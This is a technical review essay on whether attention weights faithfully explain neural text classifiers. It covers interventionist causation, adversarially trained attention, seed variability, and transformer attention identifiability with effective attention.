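In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) turn the first argument into a general claim about causation. They use the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, in which a causal explanation shows what would have happened to an outcome if its causes had been different. To find out, an investigator manipulates the supposed cause and observes the outcome. The manipulation must be surgical, which for Grimsley and colleagues means that all other variables stay the same.

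Grimsley and colleagues give two example diagrams. In one, A affects C both directly and through B, so an investigator must hold B fixed to isolate A's direct effect on C. In the other, D can affect H only through other variables. If the investigator holds all of those fixed, changing D can't affect H. They conclude that surgical intervention can't explain the relationship between D and H.

Applied to attention, their argument is as follows:

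1. A causal explanation requires surgical interventions.
2. An intervention is surgical only if all the other relevant variables stay the same.
3. Attention is one part of a larger system that includes the earlier layers, and experiments that change the weights don't hold the whole system fixed as required.
4. Attention weights therefore can't causally explain a model's output.

This argument goes further than Jain and Wallace's, since it would apply even if every shuffle changed the prediction. Grimsley and colleagues worry that heatmaps look causal but aren't, and that people who want to change a decision will act on factors that make no difference. They recommend non-causal explanations instead, including mathematical ones such as the proof that nobody can cross all the bridges of Königsberg exactly once. The derivation about identical states is also a mathematical explanation. It shows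 why two positions get equal weights, and it requires no intervention on the model.

### Is changing the weights surgical?

The conclusion depends on step 3, and for the models in the 2019 experiments step 3 seems to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four conditions, labelled M1 to M4, for an intervention in Woodward's sense. With attention weights as the supposed cause and the prediction as the outcome, they become:

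- **M1:** The intervention alone determines the weights, so it breaks the link between them and their usual causes.
- **M2:** The intervention doesn't affect the prediction except through the weights.
- **M3:** The intervention doesn't itself result from something that affects the prediction by another route.
- **M4:** The intervention leaves all other causes of the prediction unchanged, except those on the path from the weights to the prediction.

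M1 requires setting the weights by hand, which Wiegreffe and Pinter object to because it cuts the link between the weights and the rest of the model. But a test of what the weights cause has to cut that link. Otherwise, the states would change along with the weights, and nobody could tell which of them had changed the prediction.

M2 and M4 are easy to satisfy in a model with one attention layer. The model computes the states first and the weights from them, so changing the weights does not change the states. Jain and Wallace's pseudocode for shuffling includes a comment that the states do not change. Only the context vector and the prediction change, because the model computes them after the weights.

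Random shuffles satisfy M3, but on a strict reading the adversarial search does not, because it uses the states to choose the new weights, and the states also affect the prediction directly. This is like checking the air pressure before setting a barometer's dial by hand. For a single text this is not a problem, since the states stay the same and one can compare the two outputs. But the search selects new weights because they leave the prediction unchanged, so its results can't show what a typical change in the weights would do.

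Grimsley and colleagues also object that changes in the weights don't lead to smooth changes in the output, especially when the output is a discrete label. But in the LSTM classifier, the logit is a linear function of the weights and the probability changes smoothly with the logit, so only the label changes abruptly. The interventionist account requires only that some change in the cause changes the outcome, not that the outcome changes smoothly.

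Treating each weight as a separate cause raises a more serious difficulty. The weights must sum to 1, so one can't change while all the others stay the same. In "superb acting, slow" (contributions 3, 1 and −1, weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2), setting the weight on "acting" to zero and leaving the other two alone lowers the logit from 1.6 to 1.3. Setting it to zero and rescaling the other two, as Serrano and Smith did, raises the logit to 1.86. The first result suggests that the weight on "acting" made the prediction more positive, and the second suggests that it made the prediction less positive.

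Both methods are valid, but they make different comparisons. Removing the weight on "acting" without rescaling the others compares the word with nothing, while rescaling them compares it with the average of the other words. Anyone making a claim about the effect of one weight must therefore specify which other words, if any, receive that weight. This problem doesn't arise when the whole distribution is treated as a single cause, as in Jain and Wallace's experiments.

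Physics may offer a case where one quantity can't be set independently of another. In general relativity, a law relates the quantity that describes matter and energy to the geometry of spacetime, but one can't specify that quantity without referring to the geometry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that no intervention could therefore change the quantity surgically with respect to the geometry. Attention weights, by contrast, can be any non-negative numbers that sum to 1, and one can specify them without referring to the states.

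### When later states change too

Deep models are more complicated because changing the weights in one layer alters the states in later layers. This looks like the second diagram, in which D affects H only through other variables. But the requirement to hold everything in between fixed applies only to direct causes. Something is a total cause if intervening on it changes the outcome by any route, and M4 explicitly allows the variables along the route to change. For example, a light switch turns on a lamp only through the current in the wire. Flipping the switch would do nothing if the current were held constant, but the switch is still a total cause of the lamp turning on.

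Suppose a researcher overwrites the attention weights in layer 3 of a 12-layer transformer. The states that enter layer 3 stay the same, but the states that leave it change, and so do the attention weights in layers 4 to 12, which the model computes from the changed states. These changes are effects of the intervention and don't make it less targeted.

In a deep model, the description "different weights over the same states" is accurate for a change to layer 3 alone, but not for a change to every layer. If the researcher overwrites the weights in all 12 layers, only the first layer still averages its original vectors. An unchanged prediction would then show that two combinations of weights and states give the same result, not that other weights over the original states would do so. The same problem arises on a smaller scale in the hierarchical networks of Yang and colleagues, where changing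 the word weights changes the sentence vectors and therefore the sentence weights. Serrano and Smith avoided it by testing only the final attention layer.

### Direct and indirect effects

Other researchers have used interventionism to argue for experiments on network components. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes altering the parts of a mechanism piecemeal as the way to learn what each contributes, and compares neural networks with the brains that neuroscientists study. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, treat a network's computation as a causal graph, in which any component between input and output can be a mediator, something through which the input has its effect. They measure the importance of a mediator z by its indirect effect:

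IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, m is some measure of the output, z₁ is the value z takes naturally, and do(z = z₂) means the experimenter sets z to z₂. If z is the attention distribution and z₂ is a shuffled version of it, the intervention is Jain and Wallace's shuffling experiment. In the three-word example, putting all the weight on "superb" has an indirect effect of −0.12, which is negative because the probability rises.

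*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) brought this approach to language models. It gives models prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compares the probabilities of two continuations to measure gender bias. It then changes the prompt and intervenes on components to separate the effect that passes through a component from the effect that bypasses it. Measuring a drug's effect requires the same separation if the drug leads patients to take aspirin, which may have its own effect.

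This separation is useful for attention because a word affects both the states and the weights. Suppose someone changes "superb acting, slow" to "superb acting, gripping". The third state now contributes 3 instead of −1, and the weights become 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. An experimenter can combine either set of states with either set of weights:

| | Original weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original states | 1.6 | 1.0 |
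| New states | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The new word raises the logit by 1.0 in total. The direct effect, with the weights held at their original values, is an increase of 0.8. With the states held at their original values, the new weights lower the logit by 0.6, because they put more weight on a state that still represents "slow". With the new states, the same change in weights raises the logit by 0.2.

So one can set the weights independently of the states, but the effect depends on the states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that, in general, when causes don't simply add up, the effect of one has to be defined relative to the values of the others. For attention, no single number measures what the weights contributed apart from the vectors they multiplied.

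### Weights that the model produced on another text

Causal abstraction researchers writing for the Stanford AI Lab also reject the idea that neural networks cannot be explained causally. They describe deep learning models as closed, deterministic systems in which the causal relationships between components are fully known. In their view, the field still lacks a description that matches those relationships and that people can understand.

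They test such descriptions with interchange interventions, which replace a component's value on one input with its value on another. Their example is a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two and stores the result in a particular component before adding the third. That component should then hold 4 on the input 1, 3, 5 and 9 on the input 4, 5, 6. Inserting the 9 while the network runs on 1, 3, 5 should change the output from 4 + 5 = 9 to 9 + 5 = 14. An output of 14 is evidence for the hypothesis.

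An interchange intervention on attention would take the weights from one text and apply them to the states of another text of the same length. This meets part of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection, since the model did compute those weights, though from other states. If two positions have identical states in the second text but not in the first, the transferred weights may differ between those positions, which no scoring function could produce from identical states.

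Grimsley, in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, is pessimistic for a different reason, arguing that networks are too complex for anyone to articulate the relevant causal relationships between their parts. This is more plausible than the argument from surgical interventions, and the Stanford researchers accept that a full list of a network's operations wouldn't answer people's questions. But it is a weak argument against a single attention layer, because only a weighted average and an output layer lie between the weights and the prediction. Grimsley adds that many non-causal accounts of explanation also fail for deep networks, which makes the earlier recommendation to switch to such accounts less attractive.

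### Setting the weights or having the model produce them

Much of the disagreement comes from two similar-sounding questions: what the model would predict if someone set the weights to certain values, and what it would predict if it had produced those weights itself.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) distinguishes hard interventions, which fix a component's value (for example, by setting a neuron to zero), from soft interventions, which replace the computation that produces the value. Shuffling attention weights is a hard intervention, while changing the parameters of the scoring function is a soft one.

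When two states are identical, only the first question has an answer. Setting their weights by hand to 0.8 and 0 instead of 0.4 and 0.4 doesn't change the prediction. But we can't say what the model would have predicted if its scoring function had produced 0.8 and 0, because no scoring function can give identical states different weights. In transformers, the weights the model can produce also depend on the sizes of the query and key vectors.

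If the scoring function keeps its trained parameters, the model can produce different weights only if its states or query differ. Inferring such a difference from a change in the weights is reasoning backwards from an effect to its causes. Philosophers call this backtracking, and interventionists exclude it when they define causal effects. For example, one can infer from a low barometer reading that a storm is likely, but turning the dial by hand doesn't cause a storm.

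Comparing attention weights to a barometer gives a better defense of heatmaps than claiming that hand-set weights are illegitimate. A barometer is useful although its reading has no effect on the weather, because air pressure affects both. Attention weights could likewise indicate which states carry evidence for the prediction, even if shuffling them hardly changes the model's output. The scoring function and the output layer both take the same states as input, and training adjusts the two together. If the weights work as indicators, a failed shuffling test doesn't count against them. But this defense requires showing that high weights reliably fall on the states or words that matter, which doesn't follow from the fact that the model computed the weights.

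## Training a whole model to attend elsewhere

Hand-set weights may be suspect because no scoring function produced them. One remedy is to train another complete model and examine the weights it computes. Wiegreffe and Pinter built four tests around this idea. They used Jain and Wallace's design, a one-layer bidirectional LSTM with additive attention, on six of the same two-label datasets. They scored each model by its F1 on the positive class.

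### Equal weights from the start

Attention is unlikely to explain a model's predictions if the model does just as well without it. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether it does by fixing all T attention weights at 1/T, which makes the context vector a plain average of the encoder states, and training the rest of the network as usual.

| Dataset | F1, learned weights | F1, equal weights throughout training | Loss | Loss if equal weights come only after training |
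|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 | F1 falls to 0 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 | 0.216 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 | 0.100 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 | 0.098 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 | 0.023 |

The last column comes from Tutek and Šnajder, who trained nearly the same LSTM with ordinary attention and put in equal weights afterwards.

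Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and left 20 Newsgroups and AG News out of their other tests. They kept SST as a borderline case, although it lost only 0.001 more than 20 Newsgroups. A loss that small could easily be due to chance. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained ten LSTMs on SST that differed only in random seed, and the standard deviation in accuracy was 1.1 percentage points.

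Training a model with equal weights shows whether the task needs attention, while swapping equal weights into a model trained with attention shows whether that model depends on its learned weights. On 20 Newsgroups, the task hardly needs attention, yet the trained model loses about 0.10 when equal weights replace its own. An encoder trained with attention apparently relies on it for some of the processing that an encoder trained without attention learns to do itself. The dataset therefore remains relevant to explaining a model trained with attention.

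Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, call the argument from equal weights "far from conclusive". They hold that part of an attention distribution has no effect on the output, and that the rest is closer to uniform than the whole. Equal weights would then do little harm because they resemble the part that affects the output. This could explain why some trained models tolerate the swap, but it doesn't support reading heatmaps as explanations, since the peaks would mostly be the part with no effect. It also doesn't explain the results of Wiegreffe and Pinter's test, in which the models had equal weights from the start.

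### Variation between training runs

An adversary's attention weights are surprising only if they differ from the base model's by more than retraining with a new random seed would produce. To measure this normal variation, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models with different seeds and compared their attention weights with the base model's on each text.

On SST, the attention weights changed little when the model was retrained with different random seeds. On Diabetes, the weights for notes without the diagnosis were quite different with each seed. Jain and Wallace's search had also found very different weights for these notes, but that result is less impressive if ordinary retraining changes them a lot too.

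Madhyastha and Jain ran a larger study on most of the same datasets, with ten seeds per model and 100 in some cases. They compared the top fifth of words by attention using the Jaccard distance, which is the share of words on either list that are not on both. The distance between seeds averaged 40% to 60%, and Diabetes was the least stable dataset. That is less disagreement than it sounds, because two lists of equal length at a distance of 50% share two-thirds of their words. Two lists that each held a random fifth of the words would be at a distance of about 89%.

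*SEAT* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) cites Wiegreffe and Pinter's random-seed results as a sign that attention is unstable and therefore not faithful. But Madhyastha and Jain found that the seed also changed gradients in much the same way, along with the scores from LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around one prediction. This suggests that the models themselves differ, so the variation is evidence against the faithfulness of attention only if models with the same predictions must reason in the same way.

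Hu and colleagues' remedy is odd in this light. They replace the attention weights with new ones that keep the predictions and most of the top words, and they require that disturbing the new weights barely change the prediction. Ideally, they say, this should hold for disturbances of any size. But then no change in the weights could affect the output much, which was Jain and Wallace's objection to attention.

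### An adversary with its own parameters

The trained adversary is a separate model with its own encoder, scoring function and output layer. For each training text, Wiegreffe and Pinter minimise

loss = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

where a is the adversary and b the base model. The first term penalises predictions that differ from the base model's, and the second rewards attention weights that differ. The correct labels do not appear in the loss at all.

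λ sets how much the KL term counts relative to the other term. It has to be small because KL has no upper limit and grows quickly when the adversary puts weight where the base model had almost none. If the adversary puts all its weight on a word that the base model gave 0.001, KL is 6.9. With λ = 0.0008, that counts as much as a change of about 0.0055 in the predicted probability.

Jain and Wallace searched for new attention weights separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary is a trained model with one set of parameters for all 25,000 IMDb training reviews, and they measured its behaviour on test reviews. Their printed example is "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", which every model rates as positive with near certainty. The per-text search moved all the weight to one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary kept several words above 0.1 and stayed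 closer to the original heatmap.

These are some of the IMDb results, averaged over the test reviews:

| λ | F1 | TVD from base model | JSD from base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.906 | 0.011 | 0.043 |
| 0.0004 | 0.906 | 0.015 | 0.202 |
| 0.0008 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |
| 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.022 | 0.615 |
| 0.005 | 0.888 | 0.038 | 0.691 |

With λ = 0, the adversary is trained only to imitate the base model. At λ = 0.0008, its attention weights are quite different from the base model's, but its predictions differ by only 0.014 on average and its F1 is no worse. At λ = 0.005, the JSD between the two models' attention weights is almost at its maximum of 0.693, so the models hardly ever give weight to the same words. The adversary's F1 is still above 0.879, the F1 of the model with equal attention weights.

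### Reading the curves

Each set of results forms a curve when JSD is plotted on the horizontal axis and TVD on the vertical. If the curve stays low until far to the right, a model can attend very differently with little change in its predictions. In their 2019 slides, Wiegreffe and Pinter count this as evidence against attention as a faithful explanation. If the curve rises early, even a modest change in attention changes the predictions substantially, which they count as evidence for attention as a faithful explanation. For comparison, the same plot shows the models with other seeds, the model with equal weights and Jain and Wallace's per-input results.

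Most of the curves stay low at first, which Wiegreffe and Pinter accept as support for the claim that attention weights are easy to manipulate. But the per-input results lie well below the curves, so searching one input at a time made the weights look easier to change than they are for a whole model. The clearest early rise is for Diabetes notes with the diagnosis, where a few words are near-certain evidence of it.

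On SST, when λ goes from 0.00052 to 0.000525, JSD jumps from 0.150 to 0.514 while TVD stays at 0.036. Training seems to end in one of two quite different solutions, with little in between, so a smooth curve through these points would be misleading.

For each dataset, Wiegreffe and Pinter picked the adversary with the best F1 among those with an average JSD above 0.4. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) later trained adversaries with the same values of λ in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, and the last two columns show their results.

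| Dataset | F1, base model | F1, adversary | TVD | JSD | TVD, repeat | JSD, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 | 0.021 | 0.464 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 | 0.020 | 0.384 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 | 0.036 | 0.316 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 | 0.021 | 0.482 |

The repeat confirms the main result, though the JSD values vary too much for the exact position of a point to mean much. The SST figures may also be slightly too favorable, because Wiegreffe and Pinter used the loss on the test set to decide when to stop training. On AG News, which Wiegreffe and Pinter had dropped, Wen and colleagues reached a JSD of 0.664 with a TVD of only 0.009. That fits the test with equal weights, since a model should be able to attend almost anywhere on a task that doesn't need attention.

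So two complete models can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention weights. How different the weights can be depends on the task. When Wiegreffe and Pinter pushed the Diabetes adversary to the maximum JSD, its F1 fell to 0.643, below the 0.706 of a model that weights all words equally.

The adversary's encoder states change along with its attention weights, so these results don't show that the weights can vary independently of the states. A stricter test would freeze the base model's encoder and train only the scoring function to attend elsewhere.

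Wen and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new attention module from scratch, using the ordinary training objective. The new module matched the original, or did slightly better, at giving the most attention to the states that were most informative about the output. The states therefore seem to influence what a scoring function learns under normal training. It remains an open question how much an adversarial objective could change the attention weights with the same states.

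### Lending the weights to a simpler network

The remaining test checks whether attention weights are useful outside the model that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the LSTM with a small network that processes each word separately, and took the attention weights from elsewhere. The network had to use those weights for each text in both training and testing, so it could learn how each word relates to the label but not how much weight to give each word.

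| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Base LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple network did better with the base LSTM's weights than with weights it learned for itself. With them, the network reached 0.905 on IMDb, as good as the LSTM they came from. It also did better on every dataset than an LSTM trained with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that the attention weights contain a measure of word importance that doesn't depend on one particular model.

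On SST and IMDb, the network did worse with the adversary's weights than it would have with equal weights. A classifier that calls every text positive would get an F1 of about 0.67 on either dataset. With the adversary's weights, the network scored below that on SST (0.592) and barely above it on IMDb (0.700).

These adversaries all had λ = 0.001 and were more extreme than the ones with the best F1. For IMDb, the JSD was 0.615, compared with 0.405 for the one with the best F1. The poor guide scores therefore don't show how well the milder adversaries' weights would have done.

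Anemia is an exception: the adversary's weights score 0.932 and the base model's score 0.931. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that most of its texts are positive and that a few words tend to reveal the answer, which makes good weights hard to replace. The Anemia adversary was also the closest to its base model, with a JSD of 0.576. Scores also have less room to fall, since equal weights already reach 0.873.

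The Diabetes results only partly fit the general claim. On that dataset, the adversary's weights scored far below the base model's but well above equal weights. The adversary itself had an F1 of only 0.690, so its weights may have scored low partly because it was a worse model.

### Whether a useful guide is a faithful explanation

The guide test counters the objection that attention heatmaps highlight arbitrary words, since a network that processes one word at a time could hardly benefit from the base model's weights if they were arbitrary. But their usefulness to that network doesn't establish that the base model worked in the way its heatmap suggests.

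The simple network processes words separately, but its weights come from an LSTM that has read the whole text, including at test time. The weights can therefore encode the LSTM's prediction. For example, an LSTM could store its prediction in every encoder state, so that any weights give the same output, and happen to attend to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. The simple network would learn to associate "the" with positive reviews and "a" with negative ones, and would match the LSTM's accuracy. The weights would help the simple network even though neither word made any difference to the LSTM's prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same objection to judging explanations by how much they help people.

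Real attention weights are probably not as strange as those in the example, and the base model's heatmaps tend to highlight sensible words. The example only shows that a good guide score can't rule out such weights.

The opposite failure is more likely to matter for the adversary. If an LSTM's state at the full stop holds evidence from other words, a large weight there accurately reflects the state but is useless to a network whose only input at that position is the full stop. The adversary's training pushes its attention away from the words the base model weighted heavily, which favours using states of this kind.

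Wen and colleagues' results support this interpretation. They ranked the states in each text by attention weight, pooled the states of equal rank across texts, and estimated the mutual information between each pool and the model's output. They measured how well the ranking by attention agreed with the ranking by mutual information, using a version of Kendall's τ that gives more importance to the top ranks. For ordinary LSTMs with additive attention, τ averaged 0.92. For the adversaries, it was only 0.02 to 0.09 lower than for the corresponding base models. The states with the most attention were still the most informative about the adversary's own predictions, even though the words at those positions were often uninformative.

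An adversary's heatmap can therefore be roughly right about the model's states but wrong about the words. This weakens the inference that weights that are bad guides are also bad explanations, at least for states. Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument is stronger for words, because a heatmap that gives weight to words that contain no evidence will mislead readers whatever the states contain.

### Criticisms of the trained adversary

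Tutek and Šnajder ran the same kind of test, with JSD instead of KL in the loss, and found it hard to draw conclusions from. One of their objections is that the adversary learns from the base model's predictions rather than the correct labels, so it has to copy the base model's mistakes. They expect this to push it towards the same patterns in the data, and so towards similar attention. If they are right, the test understates how differently an equally accurate model could attend.

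Wiegreffe and Pinter asked whether different attention weights can produce the same predictions, so their adversary has to match the base model's mistakes too. This requirement would matter if the question were how many good models there are. Even with it, the IMDb adversary reached a JSD of 0.691 between its weights and the base model's, which shows that a model can imitate another's predictions with very different attention weights.

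Their other objection is that a high JSD is ambiguous. In the review that calls a film both "terrible" and "a waste of time", the adversary may have moved its attention from one good reason to the other, or to an irrelevant word such as "was". JSD may be equally high in both cases, and telling them apart requires knowing which words are good evidence. The guide test helps because a network could learn just as well from "waste" as from "terrible". The low guide scores on SST and IMDb suggest that those adversaries had mostly moved their attention to words with little evidence of their own.

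Tutek and Šnajder still report the results for completeness. Models with masked-word training, which ties each state more closely to its word, generally had to change their predictions more than the base model to reach the same JSD, except at one outlying point on Diabetes. So whole models, like single predictions, seem to depend more on their attention weights when the states are less alike.

The amount of training data also affects the result. When Naim and Asher reran the method, the root-mean-square difference between the adversary's predictions and the base model's was 0.01 on AG News (60,000 training texts), 0.03 on IMDb (25,000), 0.08 on SST (6,355) and 0.20 on 20 Newsgroups (1,426). A model trained on few texts may fail to match another's predictions for reasons unrelated to attention. The fairest measure of the effect of attending elsewhere is therefore the rise in TVD above that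 of the λ = 0 model, which on SST already differs from the base model by 0.032.

Wen and colleagues tried to extend the method to question answering on bAbI and to the sentence pairs of SNLI, but could not get adversaries with different attention. This agrees with the shuffling experiments, in which the same tasks depended heavily on the weights, and may mean that attention is a better guide there than in classification. But they mention the failure in a single sentence and don't say which settings they tried. The values of λ that work for two-label classification may be wrong for a task with many possible answers.

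### The joint talk of 2023

In December 2023, the two opposing papers' first authors gave a talk together at a workshop. The organisers had asked researchers who disagreed to go over their results jointly, according to NLP News' *The Big Picture of AI Research*, and the speakers met several times to prepare.

Jain and Wiegreffe kept the 2019 account of the curves but added another interpretation of the ones that rise early. The differences in TVD are small even for those curves, and attention already varies a good deal between random seeds. On this interpretation, early-rising curves don't support attention as a faithful explanation either.

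The IMDb figures support this. Going from λ = 0 to 0.0008 raises JSD from 0.043 to 0.405 but TVD by only 0.003. The Diabetes figures are less convincing because the average doesn't show which notes changed. At λ = 0.001, the average TVD is only 0.051, but F1 drops from 0.775 to 0.690. About a fifth of the test notes are positive, so if the whole change fell on them, their average TVD would be 0.26. A small average can therefore include large changes on the texts someone would want to explain.

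The speakers agreed on a good deal. Both had wanted faithful explanations of individual predictions, and both search methods had found adversarial weights, with varying success. They also agreed that the answer depends on the dataset and the model, and that different valid experiments can lead to different views of how useful a model's internals are. They attributed part of the difficulty to the lack of a ground truth for faithfulness, which means researchers have to persuade others that they are testing for the right properties. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether attention was necessary for good performance, hard to manipulate and useful out of context.

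By then, Jain and Wiegreffe no longer considered attention very useful for explaining individual predictions, given the kinds of tasks the field had become interested in. They still thought it mattered for understanding how transformers work in general.

They had also worked together on a design that avoids the dispute. A BERT model's attention scores select a short piece of the text, and a classifier makes its prediction from that piece alone. The words outside it can't directly influence the classifier, so there is no need to argue over how much weight they had. The design doesn't explain why the model selected that piece.

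## When transformer attention weights are uniquely determined

A trained adversary only has to match a prediction, which in a two-label task is a single number. A transformer head outputs much more (64 numbers at every position in BERT), so its output might leave less room for other weights. Brunner and colleagues worked out how much. They call a head's attention weights identifiable if the head's output on a given text determines them uniquely when everything else is known, including the states and the parameters. This differs from token identifiability, which concerns whether one can recover a word from its state.

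### Counting the free directions

Let n be the number of tokens and A the head's n × n matrix of attention weights, with one row for each position that issues a query. The head multiplies the states E by a value matrix W_V, averages the results using A, and multiplies by H, its share of the layer's output matrix:

A E W_V H = A T, where T = E W_V H

From here on, T stands for this matrix and not for the length of the text. Its t-th row is what the head would output if token t had all the weight. The argument has four steps:

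1. The rank of a product can't exceed the rank of any of its factors. W_V has only d_v columns, where d_v is the length of a value vector, so T has rank at most min(n, d_v).
2. If n is greater than d_v, some rows of T are combinations of others. There are then non-zero row vectors ã with ãT = 0, and adding one of them to a row a of A leaves the output unchanged, since (a + ã)T = aT. These vectors form the left null space of T, which has at least n − d_v dimensions.
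3. The new weights must still sum to 1, so the entries of ã must sum to 0. This one extra equation removes at most one dimension and leaves at least n − d_v − 1.
4. The new weights must not be negative. Every entry of a comes from a softmax and is therefore positive, so a small enough multiple of ã keeps them all positive. The largest allowed multiple is the smallest value of a_i / (−ã_i) among the negative entries of ã.

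BERT accepts up to 512 tokens and has value vectors of length 64, so at full length each row of attention weights can vary in at least 512 − 64 − 1 = 447 independent directions without changing the attention head's output. With 65 tokens or fewer, there may be no such directions.

"Superb acting, slow" is the smallest possible case. It has three tokens and values of length 1, which leaves 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 free direction, (1, −2, 1). Moving the weights forward or backward along this direction until one of them reaches zero gives the two alternatives in the original table.

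Jain and Wallace allowed the prediction to change by up to 0.01. Here the head's output is the same, so every later layer receives the same input and the prediction can't change.

### Existence and distance

The theorem shows that other weights exist, but they may look the same in a heatmap. Brunner and colleagues point out that the weights can barely move in a direction that lowers a weight already close to zero, and a softmax over hundreds of tokens produces many such weights.

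A simple bound shows when the largest weight can't move far. Suppose that, in some direction, one token's row of T lies ahead of every other row by at least g, and that the rows differ by at most R in that direction. If the token has weight α, and β is its weight in some alternative with the same output, then

1 − β ≤ (R / g)(1 − α)

In the three-word example, "superb" contributes 3 and the others contribute 1 and −1, so g is 2 and R is 4. If "superb" had a weight of 0.95, no alternative could give it less than 0.90. A sharply peaked row can therefore be almost fixed despite its 447 free directions, if the token at the peak has an unusual value vector. If that vector is close to an average of the others, the weight can move to other tokens.

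### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed a way to remove the undetermined part. They split each row of weights into a component inside the left null space of T and a component at right angles to it. The first has no effect on the output, and they call the second effective attention:

A⊥ = A − (projection of A onto the left null space of T)

In BERT, on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, effective attention was identical to raw attention below 64 tokens, as the theorem predicts, and the correlation between them fell as the passages got longer. Raw attention to the separator token, which marks the end of each sentence or passage in BERT's input, peaked in the middle layers, but this peak disappeared in effective attention. This supports an earlier argument, based on gradients, that attention to the separator does nothing. The peaks on full stops and commas in the last layers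 also disappeared.

In one passage about the children of military families, effective attention also removed the weight on the classification token. With the weight on both special tokens removed, the largest off-diagonal weight linked "make" to a "them" 48 positions away that refers to the same people as the object of "make". Brunner and colleagues warn against concluding much from a single passage.

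Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, compared raw and effective attention on five language-understanding tasks. They computed the null space with a singular value decomposition of the value matrix and used a classifier to sort attention maps by visual pattern. Maps with vertical stripes, which mostly come from attention to special tokens, made up 35.5% of raw maps and 13.6% of effective maps on a sentence-similarity task. In effective attention, separators and punctuation had less weight on most tasks, and nouns, verbs and pronouns had more. The classification token kept its weight, contrary to the example from Brunner and colleagues.

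The size of these differences is a little puzzling. One of the five tasks uses the Microsoft paraphrase pairs from the token-recovery experiment. These pairs average 58 tokens, so the two kinds of attention should be identical for many of them. A possible explanation is that the calculation included padding, the empty positions that bring short texts up to a standard length. Padding would enlarge the null space with directions that shift weight to positions the model can't attend to.

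### What effective attention measures

Brunner and colleagues describe effective attention as the part of the weights that actually affects the output. The three-word example shows why this is misleading. T is the column (3, 1, −1), and the component of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) along it is

(1.6 / 11) × (3, 1, −1) ≈ (0.44, 0.15, −0.15)

These effective weights reproduce the logit of 1.6, but they sum to 0.44 and one is negative. This is possible because the projection preserves the output but does not require the weights to be positive or sum to 1. Brunner and colleagues accept this and suggest that the signs may be informative.

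The bigger problem is that the effective weights barely depend on the original weights. They are the contributions 3, 1 and −1 scaled down, and the original weights determine only the scale factor. The first alternative in the table, (0.3, 0.7, 0), has exactly the same effective attention, including −0.15 on "slow", even though it gives that word no weight.

Effective attention depends on A only through the output AT, and it is the shortest vector of weights that would produce that output. It therefore describes what we can infer about the weights from the output and the value vectors. The missing peak on the separator means that much less weight there could produce the same output, perhaps because the separator's value vector is small, not that the model gave the separator less weight.

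### Keeping the weights a distribution

Naim and Asher object that negative weights are hard to interpret as a mixture of tokens. Their "efficient attention" removes only the changes that preserve both the output and the sum of the weights, by projecting out the null space of T with a column of ones added. For "superb acting, slow", this gives the weights (0.483, 0.333, 0.183), which sum to 1, produce an output of 1.6 and are similar to the original weights. Both alternatives in the table project to these same weights.

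Efficient attention can include negative weights, so it isn't always a true probability distribution. If the model had given "superb" 0.98 and the other two words 0.01 each, the projection would be about (0.82, 0.33, −0.15), which has the right sum and the right logit but a negative weight on "slow". Naim and Asher also claim to prove that efficient attention is never negative, but their induction step wrongly treats n of the n + 1 weights as a smaller case of the same problem, even though those n weights generally don't sum to 1.

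One could instead choose the shortest alternative whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Brunner and colleagues considered this but found it unclear how to interpret, because the part it removes would no longer match the part that has no effect on the output.

The experiments support the theory less than they appear to. Naim and Asher found that the base model and Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary have similar efficient attention when their predictions are close. The theory guarantees this similarity only for two sets of weights over the same encoder states, but a trained adversary has its own encoder. To show that different efficient attention changes the prediction, Naim and Asher replaced each weight α_t with 1 − α_t. For a text of 100 words, the new weights sum to 99 instead of 1, so the context vector may be many times its usual length, and a change in the prediction is unsurprising.

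### Weights that queries and keys can produce

The null-space theorem concerns only the averaging step. In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) object that alternative weights should count only if the head could have computed them, which is the reachability requirement again. The scores a transformer head can compute are limited because the score matrix, QKᵀ / √d_k, has rank at most d_k, the length of a key. In the original transformer, d_k is 64, so a 512 × 512 score matrix has rank at most 64.

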